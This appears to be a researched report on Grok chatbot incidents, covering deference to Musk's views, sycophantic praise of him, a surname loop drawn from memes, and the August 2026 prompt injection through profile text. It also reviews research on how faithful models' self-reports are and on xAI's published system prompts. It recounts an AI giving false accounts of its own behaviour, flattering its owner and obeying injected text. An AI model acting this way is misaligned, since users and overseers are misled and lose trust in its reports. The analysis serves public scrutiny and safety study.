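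Whether Grok turned to Musk's views also depended on the topic. When AFP asked "Should we colonize Mars?", Grok looked up Musk's latest posts about Mars and gave his opinion as its main answer, according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. Asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok studied the polls and found that Musk's recent posts did not mention the election, but still warned that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage could conflict with Musk's vision. Musk did not come up for most of AFP's questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that questions about abortion and immigration also led Grok to Musk, while one about the best type of mango did not.

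These reports describe individual runs. They show that the behavior was easy to reproduce, but not how often it occurred or whether the searches changed any answers. Grok chose Israel after reading Musk's posts and Palestine after reading about itself, but with so few runs the difference could be chance.

### An instruction or an inference

Willison doubted that the cause was another line in the system prompt, like those in February and May. Grok readily repeated its prompt, which didn't mention Musk and told it to search for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions. Willison also asked for the search tool's instructions, and they didn't mention Musk either. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so when someone asked for its opinion, it looked for Musk's as the nearest thing to its own. The change from "you"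 to "one" fits this guess well, because only the question with "you" asks for Grok's own view.

Willison posted the recited prompt on GitHub (2025), where a commenter pointed out that the tool specification was missing. An instruction that Grok never repeated, or code outside the prompt, might still have directed the searches. But a hidden rule to consult Musk would not explain why Grok searched for its own past statements in one run. Both searches make sense if the model was looking for an opinion it could present as its own.

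The visible prompt may have contributed in a less direct way. Read points out in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that Grok's reasoning seemed to take the word "stakeholders" as a reference to Musk. If so, an instruction meant to ensure balance helped cause the opposite. xAI soon dropped the word. In GitHub's *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of the prompt from two days later, the line mentions only "all parties", and it now classes the opinions of X users, who include Musk, as biased along with those of the media.

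On July 15, xAI gave an explanation that closely matched Willison's. It said the model reasons that an AI has no opinion but, knowing it is Grok 4 by xAI, searches for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". xAI could examine the model and its logs, so its agreement is some evidence for this explanation. But Willison's post had already been public for four days, and xAI published no test of its own, so the two explanations may not be independent.

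Some observers suspected that training caused the behavior. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect quoted by the Associated Press in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, said it seemed "baked into the core of Grok". xAI first responded on July 13 by adding a comment to the prompt, quoted by The Decoder, that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works." This also suggests that training was involved, because xAI would have had no reason to change the model if it thought a sentence in the prompt was the whole problem.

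Training could have produced the habit without anyone asking for it. xAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats what earned it high scores, and it taught Grok 4, unlike Grok 3, to use certain tools, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. If the people or programs grading the answers preferred those closer to Musk's opinions, which nobody has shown, looking up his posts would have been a reliable way to score well. Read suggests the training text alone may have been enough, since it must have included a lot of writing about Grok's supposed resemblance to Musk. In early July the @grok account answered a question about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. Wyatt Walls, who had posted the February instruction, took this as a hint that the bot was already running on Grok 4.

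The two explanations overlap, because even a model that infers whose opinion to consult relies on a tendency it got from training. They differ on whether training instilled a habit of deferring to whoever made the model or to Musk in particular. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) offers a design for testing this. When existing models were told that they were "Kingo", an invented assistant, they strongly preferred Ramp AI, the invented company that had supposedly trained Kingo. A tester could give Grok 4 an invented identity and maker in the same way, keeping the questions and search tools fixed and running each version several hundred times.

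| Model and stated identity | Prediction if the model defers to its maker | Prediction if training rewarded agreement with Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, told that xAI built it | Searches for Musk | Searches for Musk |
| Grok 4, told that it is Kingo, built by Ramp AI | Searches for Ramp AI's owner | Still searches for Musk |
| Another company's model, told that it is Grok 4, built by xAI | Searches for Musk | No special interest in Musk |

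Deleting the line about xAI would not be enough, because Grok may have learned its name and maker in training. For the same reason, the second row could give a mixed result. The third would probably depend on the model, since knowing who built it evidently doesn't shift every model's answers in the same direction. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level general AI by 2035, and varied the company tagged in a post on the subject. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 percent higher when the post tagged its maker, Anthropic, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one about 3.9 percent lower when the post tagged its maker, Google.

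To find out whether Musk's posts changed Grok's answers, the tester would also have to replace them with invented posts taking the other side.

### The surname loop

On July 13, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more powerful version that cost $300 a month, to return only its surname. It answered "Hitler". Goodside then posted a recording of five separate chats, all with that answer. Tech Issues Today (2025) collected results from other users. Some also got "Hitler" from the ordinary Grok 4, while others got "Smith", "4" or "none".

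The answer came about in stages:

1. On July 8, the reply bot called itself "MechaHitler".
2. News reports and jokes about this spread across X and the web.
3. Users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched for one and found the meme.
4. Grok answered "Hitler", users posted the answer, and those posts turned up in later searches.

A screenshot in Tech Issues Today shows the last stage, in which Grok's reasoning cites recent X posts reporting that Grok 4 Heavy gives its surname as "Hitler". By then the model could have reached the same answer from people's reports of its earlier answers, without the original meme.

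The repetitions are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because five chats on the same day probably drew on much the same search results. Every widely shared success also made the next one more likely. Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents in parallel, which compare their findings before it answers. This can catch an error that only one agent makes, but if all the agents retrieve the same jokes, they will tend to give the same answer.

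The surname answer has a different cause from most of the July 8 posts, even though Hitler appears in both. A model can repeat a name it finds in a search about itself without being inclined toward Nazism. Tech Issues Today mentions screenshots of other chatbots giving the same answer, which would support this explanation, although a screenshot may leave out what the user wrote beforehand. Grok's training still contributed, because a model with better judgment would have recognized the name as mockery or answered that it had no surname.

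xAI dealt with the problem in the prompt. As Willison reports, a new instruction declared outside sources untrustworthy on Grok's "identity, behavior, or preferences" and advised against searching in such cases. Grok was to represent the identity it already knew. The deployed prompt printed in *Don't Change My View* (2025) has a further line requiring Grok to reject any inappropriate earlier output of its own that it finds in search results. For the Musk searches, xAI added that answers must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

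### Why a successful fix does not reveal the cause

Even if these instructions worked perfectly, they would not show that the prompt had caused either problem. On July 8, xAI had removed instructions, but a week later it added some. The earlier prompt had contained nothing about surnames or Musk's opinions to remove. When a new prohibition stops a behavior, this shows that the model obeys the prohibition, but the behavior may have come from training, search results or something else.

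xAI also changed several things within days, so even the question of which line worked has no clear answer. The copy of the prompt from July 13 already contains the rule about identity. Since that rule discourages searching when a question concerns Grok's preferences, it could have stopped the searches for Musk's views before xAI added the line about independent analysis. The same copy permits Grok to ignore a forced format on political questions, and "one word answer only" is just such a format. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that the July 15 update also removed the permission for politically incorrect claims and called for diverse sources on controversial subjects. (The New York Times found xAI restoring such a permission that day, so the two reports may concern different prompts.)

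A drawback of the rule about identity is that, without searching, Grok has no information about anything that has happened to it since its training ended, so it has to guess or say that it has none. The rule may also stop working with later models, because the articles and jokes of July 2025 are now part of the web from which companies collect training text. A model trained on them may associate Grok with Hitler before it searches for anything.

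### The August suspension

On Monday, August 11, X suspended the @grok account, for less than half an hour by users' estimates. When it came back, users asked it what had happened. Gizmodo (2025) quotes three answers. One was that X had suspended Grok over "inappropriate posts", which xAI had since removed. Another, taken from screenshots that Gizmodo could not verify, was that X had suspended Grok for accusing Israel and the United States of committing genocide in Gaza. The third was that there had been no suspension and the rumor was "likely misinformation".

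RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), which carries an AFP report, lists other explanations Grok gave for its suspension, including technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had flagged. The Standard's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* quotes Grok telling an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters to make it "more engaging" and less "politically correct", and that its resulting bluntness about Gaza had set off flags for hate speech.

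The denial was false, and nothing supports any of the other answers. Some of them are compatible, since a post about Gaza could have led to complaints, and complaints to a suspension under the policy on hateful conduct. But the decision to suspend an account takes place in X's systems, and the model has no access to it unless someone puts a record of it into the model's input. Grok did have material for a plausible story. Its answer to AFP uses words from xAI's public explanation of the July 8 posts, including "engaging" and "politically correct".

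Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." He was almost certainly right that Grok didn't know. He did not say what the error was or who had made it, though as the owner of X he could have found out. According to AFP, nobody gave an official reason.

News reports presented Grok's guesses as facts. Gizmodo began its article by reporting that X had suspended the chatbot for what X "vaguely described" as inappropriate posts, but the only source it quoted for that description was the Grok account. In May, some reports had also attributed Grok's explanation of its Holocaust reply to xAI.

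### Reciting text and explaining causes

A model can copy out its system prompt just as it can copy a user's message. Others can check the copy by asking again in new conversations, with search turned off, and comparing the wording. A real prompt should come back nearly the same each time, while an invented one will usually vary. Both the February instruction and the prompt in which Willison looked for Musk's name came to light because Grok copied them out.

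Explaining a cause is harder, because Grok has not compared its replies with and without the instruction. It writes a plausible account from the conversation, its general knowledge and whatever it finds by searching, much as an outsider would.

On July 12, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt, and it replied that it was unable to show it. The user asked whether this was because the prompt explicitly told it not to, and Grok answered "Yes". Willison first reported this as a protective measure, but later added evidence of a display fault, in which the interface apparently failed to show formatting tags in the prompt. Grok's explanation was therefore probably wrong. Willison then noted that the prompt text users did obtain from Heavy might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, rather than from Heavy's own prompt.

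Grok's statements about its past behavior were no better. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) reports that when users shared a screenshot of a reply the bot had written in the first person as Musk, Grok called the picture fake. The reporter had a screen recording of the original. When AFP asked Grok 4 whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk's opinions, it replied that this was not "a default or mandated step". That was apparently correct about the prompt, but misleading about what Grok did when people asked whom it supported.

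Grok 4's visible reasoning is better evidence than an explanation given afterward. The log records that Grok searched for posts from Musk's account before it answered. The stated reason for the search, Musk's influence, is less certain. Grok generated that reason before the answer, so it could have affected the answer, but it may omit the deciding factor.

### Research on models' accounts of themselves

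Researchers check a model's stated reasoning by planting a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again after a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favored an option the model hadn't chosen, picked at random. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and a tester can check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

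The results vary widely. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), summarizes work in which models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. *Lie to Me* (2026) found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its traces and in none of its answers. The figures also depend on the scoring method. Two methods in the same study put the overall rate of faithful reasoning at 69.7 and 82.6 percent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Still, people who read only the answer, as they do with the @grok account on X, will probably miss many acknowledgments that appear in the reasoning.

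In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem, whether a model's answer indicates that information supplied with the question influenced it. Most of the eleven leading models they tested rarely acknowledged information that had changed their answers, and the rest credited information that had made no difference. A model's confident reference to an instruction therefore does not prove that the instruction affected its answer. Training on pairs of answers that did and did not depend on the information considerably improved how four open models reported its influence.

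Another test of self-knowledge is whether a model can predict its own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, bias and lying under pressure, and asked the models to predict the results. A correlation of 1 between prediction and behavior would be perfect, and 0 would mean the predictions were useless. The correlation was 0.04 when models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the same models did at least as well (0.28) when asked to predict the behavior of "capable AI agents in general". Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behavior even better, at 0.35.

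The models apparently relied on a general idea of how AI assistants behave and knew very little about their own peculiarities. The recent Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models in the study showed no more self-knowledge than smaller ones. The only reliable effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rate of harmful behavior at 15 percentage points below that of a generic assistant.

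Some evidence does suggest that models can sometimes report accurately on themselves. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, described in the survey, a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on records of that behavior, which suggests that the first model had information the records lacked. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) planted a concept directly in a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything. Claude models sometimes did, and the paper concludes that models can report accurately on their internal states but do so inconsistently.

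In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) dispute how much this shows. A model might detect that something is unusual without detecting that anyone has altered its internal state. To separate the two, they added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported these as internal tampering, even when the instructions explained the difference. If Grok also can't tell a strange prompt from a change to its internal state, it can't reliably say whether xAI edited its instructions or retrained it.

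Self-reports may become more useful. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models on decisions that followed a hidden preference, and some models became able to describe that preference accurately without being trained to describe themselves. In those models, the computations behind the decision and the report were more similar than in models whose reports were wrong. xAI could look for a similar pattern in Grok, but users can't do this through a chat window.

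### Grok's May explanation reconsidered

In May, Nolan and Smith asked Grok why it had brought up South Africa in an answer about HBO. Its long reply contains several kinds of claims, some more trustworthy than others.

Grok's claim that it was instructed to accept the "white genocide" narrative could be a repetition of the actual instruction, but only if that instruction was still in its input. Nolan and Smith's article is from Thursday, May 15, when the strange replies had largely stopped. If xAI had removed the instruction by then, Grok must have got the idea from posts on X or made it up. The surviving statements from Wednesday afternoon are therefore better evidence than the more polished one from Thursday. The evidence would be stronger still if several people had got identical wording in separate chats on Wednesday.

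Grok attributed the instruction to its "creators at xAI", which is a reasonable guess about anything in a system prompt, but a prompt doesn't show who wrote it.

Grok also wrote that the instruction had overridden its usual attention to relevance and conflicted with its "core design" of giving skeptical answers based on evidence. The research gives little reason to believe this description of its own workings. The description is also flattering, since it puts all the blame on the instruction and none on Grok's design, even though the model followed the instruction.

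Grok told Nolan and Smith that the problem "has since been addressed" and that many of the replies had been removed. Both statements were true, and Grok made them before xAI had said anything in public. Grok did not need inside knowledge to make them, because users had noticed both things and it could read their posts.

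## November 2025: praise for Musk and the claim that users manipulated Grok

xAI released Grok 4.1 on Monday, November 17, 2025. Two days later, a user of X asked the @grok account who was more fit, the basketball star LeBron James or Elon Musk. Grok credited James with more "raw athleticism" but put Musk ahead in "holistic fitness" because of his 80- to 100-hour working weeks. When the user pressed for a choice, it chose Musk. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* collects similar answers, in which Grok argued that Musk's applied intelligence surpassed Einstein's theorizing and that he might beat the boxer Mike Tyson by deploying gadgets. Before long Grok was also rating him morally superior to Jesus, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

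Many of these posts began to disappear on November 20. Musk wrote that day that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me", and joked at his own expense. Engadget asked xAI several questions, including why the posts had disappeared, but received only the reply "Legacy Media Lies", so Musk's sentence remained the only explanation.

The Daily Beast (2025) describes adversarial prompting as goading an AI system into saying something its makers did not build it to say. Musk made a similar complaint in July, when he called Grok too compliant, and some users had goaded it then. The November claim is easier to check because several of the questions survive word for word.

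### Plain questions and trick questions

"Adversarial" can describe a user's motive or the wording of a question, but a model receives only the wording and the surrounding thread. One user asked, "who is the single greatest person in modern history? One name answer only, please." The user may well have hoped for a silly answer, but the question contains no trick and doesn't mention Musk. Grok named him anyway and added two sentences of reasons, although the user had asked for only a name. The demand for one name forced Grok to pick somebody, but it doesn't explain why Grok picked the owner of its own company.

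MobileSyrup (2025) attributes the question to the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev and quotes the same reply as Gizmodo, so the two articles describe a single answer. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human* (2025) reports a second answer, in which Grok told Washington Post journalists that Musk was the world's top human.

The question about LeBron James names Musk but doesn't suggest an answer, and an honest answer was easy to give. The same is true of a sillier question, which Cracked's *The Most Entertaining Moments from Grok's Praise of Elon Musk on X* quotes in full. A user asked whether Grok, if its team needed a quarterback, would have used the first pick of the 1998 NFL draft on Peyton Manning, Ryan Leaf or Elon Musk. Grok chose Musk "without hesitation", although Manning went on to the Hall of Fame.

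Other questions were plainly meant to embarrass Musk. PC Gamer describes people starting to ask them as soon as they saw how fawning Grok was, and Salon (2025) notes that the questions soon became vulgar and increasingly ludicrous. Users asked how Musk compared with others at degrading or criminal acts, and Grok ranked him first at those too, although apparently they had to press it and its answers tended to turn to rockets. Musk's description of these users is therefore fair.

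But the users' method worked only because Grok already favored Musk. Users chose the activity and Grok named the winner, so anyone who knew that Grok would name Musk could choose an activity at which nobody wants to win. The method would fail with a person whom Grok judged on the merits, because Grok would sometimes name someone else or decline to compare.

The dates also don't fit Musk's account well. He wrote on Thursday that the manipulation had happened "earlier today", but the fitness reply was from Wednesday, before most people knew there was a pattern to exploit.

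### Changing only the name

A few users ran their own comparisons, asking Grok nearly the same question with and without Musk in it. Gizmodo describes the first comparison below, and Cracked describes the other two.

| Question | With Musk's name | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Did population decline cause the fall of Rome? | Agreed when the user gave this as Musk's view | Disagreed when the user gave it as Bill Gates's view |
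| Was England's break with the Catholic Church inevitable, whatever Henry VIII's marriage problems? | "Yes, I largely agree" with Musk | "No, I don't fully agree" with Gates |
| Which of two photos shows the ideal masculine form, Musk in swim trunks or Michelangelo's David? | Musk, once the user identified him | David, when the user identified nobody |

The Roman comparison is flawed because the user who posted it was arguing publicly with Musk about the same question, and Grok could find Musk's side on X. Gates had probably never made such an argument. Grok might therefore have agreed with Musk because of reasons it had read, not just because of his name. This explanation is less likely for the English Reformation comparison. Grok credited Musk with "several posts and interviews" on the subject, but it may have made these up to suit the question.

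Grok gave nearly the same account of the history in both Reformation answers, and mostly just changed its verdict from yes to no. In the answer about Gates, it still wrote of "very real and powerful" forces that had made a break highly likely.

These pairs also count against a milder version of Musk's explanation, that Grok agrees with whoever is asking. xAI did find Grok 4.1 more likely than Grok 4 to accept a user's mistaken suggestion, but a model that was merely agreeable should have agreed with Gates as well.

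The photo test is the cleanest of the three because the pictures stayed the same and the user only added a sentence. However, it lacks a control in which the sentence falsely identifies the man as another billionaire. Mentioning Musk may have hinted that the user wanted to hear about him, and this control would have shown whether any famous name had that effect.

All three comparisons come from screenshots, apparently with one run of each version, and people shared them because they were funny. If Grok had answered yes or no at random, one pair in four would have favored Musk over Gates. With thousands of people trying, some such pairs would have appeared by chance. The three comparisons all point the same way and are good reasons to run a proper test, but they can't replace one.

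### Grok 4.1 and the published prompt

The new model was the most obvious possible cause, and Engadget noted that its release closely coincided with the praise. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History,'* went further and said someone had tweaked Grok in the previous several days to treat Musk like a god. Cracked wrote that Grok had been retrained. Both inferred this from Grok's replies, which don't show whether a change was deliberate or accidental.

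The timing ties the outcry to Grok 4.1 less closely than it seems to. *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 AI model with sharper emotional intelligence* (2025) reports that xAI had tested the model on live traffic during a two-week silent rollout. Some users had therefore been talking to Grok 4.1 since early November, but the outcry began only after the official release. xAI may have changed something else around November 17, or few people may have asked the right question before then.

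The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) describes a more useful test. Its reporter asked the private chatbot to compare Musk with LeBron James, and it said James had "a significantly better physique". xAI had released Grok 4.1 in its apps, so if the new model's weights were enough to cause the praise, the private chatbot should have produced it too. The difference between the two bots' answers may be smaller than The Verge suggests, since physique is narrower than fitness and the reply bot had also said James had the better body. The test was also a single question. Still, the result suggests that the praise came from something specific to the reply bot, such as its prompt, the posts it retrieves or a different version of the model.

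Retrieved posts may have reinforced the praise as the week went on. By Thursday, Grok's remarks about Musk were all over X, and the bot could find them when it searched, much as Grok 4 had found the "MechaHitler" jokes in July. This can't explain the first replies, which came before there were any such posts to find.

The published prompt contains no apparent instruction to flatter Musk. The Verge found that xAI had updated it three days earlier, adding a ban on "snarky one-liners" and a rule, much like the one from July, against basing answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier Grok posts. A model can follow this rule and still call Musk the greatest person in history, because the rule doesn't restrict the model's own opinion of him. The rule may even have made the flattery slightly worse by including Musk's name in the prompt for every reply. xAI could have tested this by deleting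 the name.

Grok had insisted that Musk could score four points in overtime at the Super Bowl. When a user asked it to elaborate, the answer included the words "data shows [relevant fact if known]", according to PC Gamer. This is weak evidence for a secret instruction. The placeholder might be part of a template from Grok's instructions, but language models are trained on many forms and templates and sometimes produce empty placeholders without being given one.

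Grok had not always been so admiring of Musk. In a thread about X blocking accounts in Turkey, it wrote that he was balancing his principles against business interests. Migliarini and colleagues reproduce the thread from their collection of reply-bot threads, which runs from March to early October 2025. Because the collection ends a month before the praise, it can't show when Grok's replies about Musk changed, or whether they changed only for questions that invited a ranking.

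After Musk's post, Grok's answers became only slightly more restrained. The Independent quotes one that placed Musk's intelligence "among the top 10 minds in history", alongside Leonardo da Vinci and Newton.

### What a fair count would show

Screenshots can't show how often Grok preferred Musk, because people shared the absurd replies and had little reason to post ordinary ones. To test Musk's explanation, someone would have to write neutral questions in advance, ask each one many times in fresh threads with search switched off, and count every answer.

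Suppose Grok were asked 1,000 times who the greatest person in modern history is. If it never named Musk, it would be reasonable to attribute the answers users got naming him to manipulation or luck. If it named him 500 times, manipulation could be ruled out. A result of 20 would be harder to judge, since some thoughtful people might also choose Musk. That result would matter little if other companies' models named him equally often, but a good deal if they never did.

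Other questions need a different standard. The question of whether LeBron James is fitter than Musk has a clear answer, so a sound system should almost never get it wrong. For questions that ask whether the bot agrees with someone, the test is how much its rate of agreement differs from one person to another. A bot that agrees with Musk 80 percent of the time and with Gates 75 percent is too agreeable in general, but if it agreed with Gates only 20 percent of the time, it would be favoring Musk.

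The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), shows how to do this on a large scale. In its tests, a model chooses between two people, for example by naming the one it trusts more to do the right thing. Each pair is run in both orders because models can favor whichever option comes first. Thousands of these choices are used to calculate a score for each person on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the model would choose that person over the other about ten times out of eleven. The method drops refusals, however, so a model that usually declined to choose, but picked Musk whenever it did answer, would look like one that always chose him. The dashboard also uses a plain system prompt and newer models, including Grok 4.3, whereas investigating the events of November 2025 would have required testing the reply bot as it was that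 week.

The closest thing to a count from around that time is a small test from January 2026, described in The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*. It used a demonstration by the nonprofit CivAI that puts the same questions to 20 models. In one question, the model picks its favorite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four heads of AI companies: Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. In ten runs, Grok 4.1 Fast, a faster variant of the November model, chose Musk every time, as did Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. Grok 3 and nearly all the other models preferred Gandhi.

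If the demonstration generated a new answer each time, ten out of ten implies a true rate above roughly 74 percent. Everyone who uses the demonstration gets the same neutral question, so nobody had manipulated these models. No other company's model chose its own chief executive, so having that person on the list doesn't by itself explain the result. Grok Code Fast 1 came out in August 2025, so its preference probably dates from before Grok 4.1.

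This is limited evidence about the reply bot. CivAI's *AI Opinions* notes that models' answers change with the role they are told to play, and The Decoder doesn't give the system prompt used with the question. Preferring Musk to three of his competitors and Gandhi is also much less extreme than judging him fitter than LeBron James. But this preference, together with the answers to plain questions, makes it much more likely that Grok already favored Musk than that users manipulated it into doing so. It is unknown whether the preference came from training, unpublished instructions or both.

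### August 2026: accusations planted in profiles

Musk's word "manipulated" fits a later incident better. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that users got Grok to publicly repeat statements from their own X profiles that falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and called for his assassination. An earlier IBTimes UK report dates the posts to Tuesday, August 11. This was a prompt injection, in which the bot treated profile text as instructions.

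Changing the name would distinguish this case from the one in November. If the users had written about someone else in their profiles, the bot would presumably have repeated that too, because they supplied the content. In November, the users' wording stayed nearly the same, but the answer changed when they named Musk.

Grok's own explanation was a "prompt-injection glitch". Its explanations of its own behavior had been unreliable in 2025, but anyone who saw a post could check this one by comparing the post with the profile of the user who had prompted it.

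The people who wrote the accusations are responsible for them, but xAI was responsible for the weakness, because it decides whether the model receives profile text and how the system marks that text as coming from a stranger. Low failure rates do little to protect a public bot from such attacks. In xAI's tests of Grok 4.1 on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for models that use tools, injection attacks succeeded 5 percent of the time when the model reasoned first and 1 percent when it did not. Those figures are for an older model in a different setting. Even at 1 percent, though, a person who made 70 independent attempts would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and other X users could then copy the attempt that worked.

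## Publishing Grok's system prompts: what outsiders could and could not check

### What xAI put on GitHub

On May 15, 2025, the day after Grok's replies about South Africa, xAI opened a GitHub repository called grok-prompts. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports that the company promised to publish a changelog along with the prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the public would have a say on every change.

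GitHub suits this purpose because it stores each change as a "commit", a dated entry showing which lines the owner added and removed. Users can also copy a whole repository to their own accounts. By October 2025, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed 358 such copies, so the company could hardly have rewritten the history without somebody noticing.

Much of the first prompt was routine. The opening lines, which AI Futures Project reprints, identify the model as Grok 3, built by xAI, and say it can analyze X profiles and posts, read uploaded images and PDFs, search the web and X, and remember earlier conversations. The reply bot's file was more opinionated and included a line about being "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority.

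The collection of published prompts grew over the year. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a November comparison of AI companies, lists prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 (on the website and on X), the reply bot, and Grok Explain, which explains posts. It also lists "injected prefix prompts" for models that xAI serves through the API.

Programmers who query Grok through the API avoid the consumer product's prompt, but xAI may still put one of these prefixes before their text. OpenAI evidently also added hidden text. In August 2025 Willison asked its GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right one, even though he had supplied a system prompt that didn't contain it. An API test therefore tests the model together with whatever text the company adds, and xAI at least published some of what it added.

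### An outsider's edit and the first doubts

Anyone can propose an edit to a public repository by opening a "pull request", which the owner may accept or ignore. Soon after xAI published the files, an outsider proposed adding an instruction to treat the claims of white genocide as true. Some later accounts mistakenly attribute this text to xAI.

The surviving evidence doesn't show that xAI ever accepted the edit. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced by frontpage, one person remarked that the prompts hardly mentioned South Africa, and another replied with a link to pull request number 3. The link shows only that someone proposed a change. Accepting it would have been embarrassing, but it probably wouldn't have changed Grok's behavior. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, at least in July, so an edit there would have changed the public copy but not the running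 system.

Other people in the discussion were skeptical of the release. One imagined xAI deciding to "sanitize the instructions" first, and several recalled that Musk's company had published Twitter's recommendation algorithm and then left the code untouched for nearly two years. A few approved, including one who thought the files were fake but liked the pressure they put on OpenAI. The most precise objection came from a commenter under isaacfrond's *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*, who noted that the repository began with a single commit, so it had no history from before May 15, and that nothing tied its contents to the text xAI was actually using.

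### Updates by hand

The record is most detailed for July 2025. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce several commits to the reply bot's prompt, which together with the addition of July 6 give this sequence:

| July 2025 | Change to the published prompt |
|---|---|
| 6 | xAI adds the permission for politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated" |
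| 9 | xAI deletes that permission |
| 12 | xAI adds a reworded permission and tells Grok not to fear making "fair and rational criticisms" |
| 15 | xAI deletes a line that allowed vulgarity and told Grok never to parrot "the crap from context"; it adds the rule about independent analysis |

Press reports put the deletion on July 8. The researchers work mainly in Germany, where an edit made in California late that afternoon would carry the next day's date, so the two dates probably refer to the same edit. The New York Times reported that the permission returned on July 15, but the file's July 12 entry already includes a version of it.

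A commit shows when xAI published a change, which may not be when Grok started using it. Willison called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job" and wanted xAI to have the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. xAI did keep making small corrections. Willison noted, for example, that it later added the words "even when asked" to the rule telling Grok not to search for facts about its own identity.

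Updates to the repository seem to have stopped around November 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated profile of the repository from about a year after it opened, dates the last commit to six months earlier and rates xAI's responsiveness as "inactive". The same profile describes the files as actively updated, probably because its summary draws on xAI's own description. xAI released Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 during those six months. In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts of its chat products. That would have been wrong in the summer of 2025, when xAI was still updating its files.

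It is unclear whether xAI has added anything since November 2025. Three more models have come out, so the files from that month are a poor guide to the prompts of late 2026. xAI did release the code of its Grok coding agent in 2026, but that is a different product from the bot on X. People have gone back to extracting the current prompts. Trendshift, a site that tracks popular GitHub projects, lists a collection of extracted prompts that includes those for Grok 4 and Grok 4.2. The collection has about nine times as many stars (GitHub's bookmarks) as xAI's official repository.

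### Anthropic's practice

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and apps since August 2024 and promised to log changes to them. The page includes earlier versions, but its format makes them somewhat awkward to use. Willison converted the page into a set of files with artificial commit dates to compare the versions.

xAI's published prompts don't cover the API, and Future of Life Institute cites Willison's finding that they leave out the tool descriptions. Those descriptions can be long, and they influence when a model searches and what it searches for. xAI nominally disclosed more kinds of prompt than Anthropic did, but Anthropic kept publishing its prompts. At the time of the comparison, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers published no system prompts for their leading systems.

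### The argument for public prompts

*Make The Prompt Public*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, appeared while the May incident was still in the news. It argues that training new values into a model takes weeks or months, too slow for "the passing whims of an impulsive CEO", while anyone with access can edit a prompt in minutes. It also cites Google's Gemini image generator, which in 2024 drew Black and brown Vikings and Nazi soldiers because of a line in its prompt about representing all groups equally. The same line included an instruction not to reveal the guideline.

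The group argues that such edits matter because more and more people get information from chatbots. A search engine can leave an idea out, but the group thinks a chatbot could also lead people away from the idea in conversation, without their noticing. The group imagines a future Grok that nudges users toward favorable opinions of Musk, or a chatbot that answers a sad user with an advertisement for an antidepressant. Its larger fear is that the owners of far more capable systems could use secret instructions to take power.

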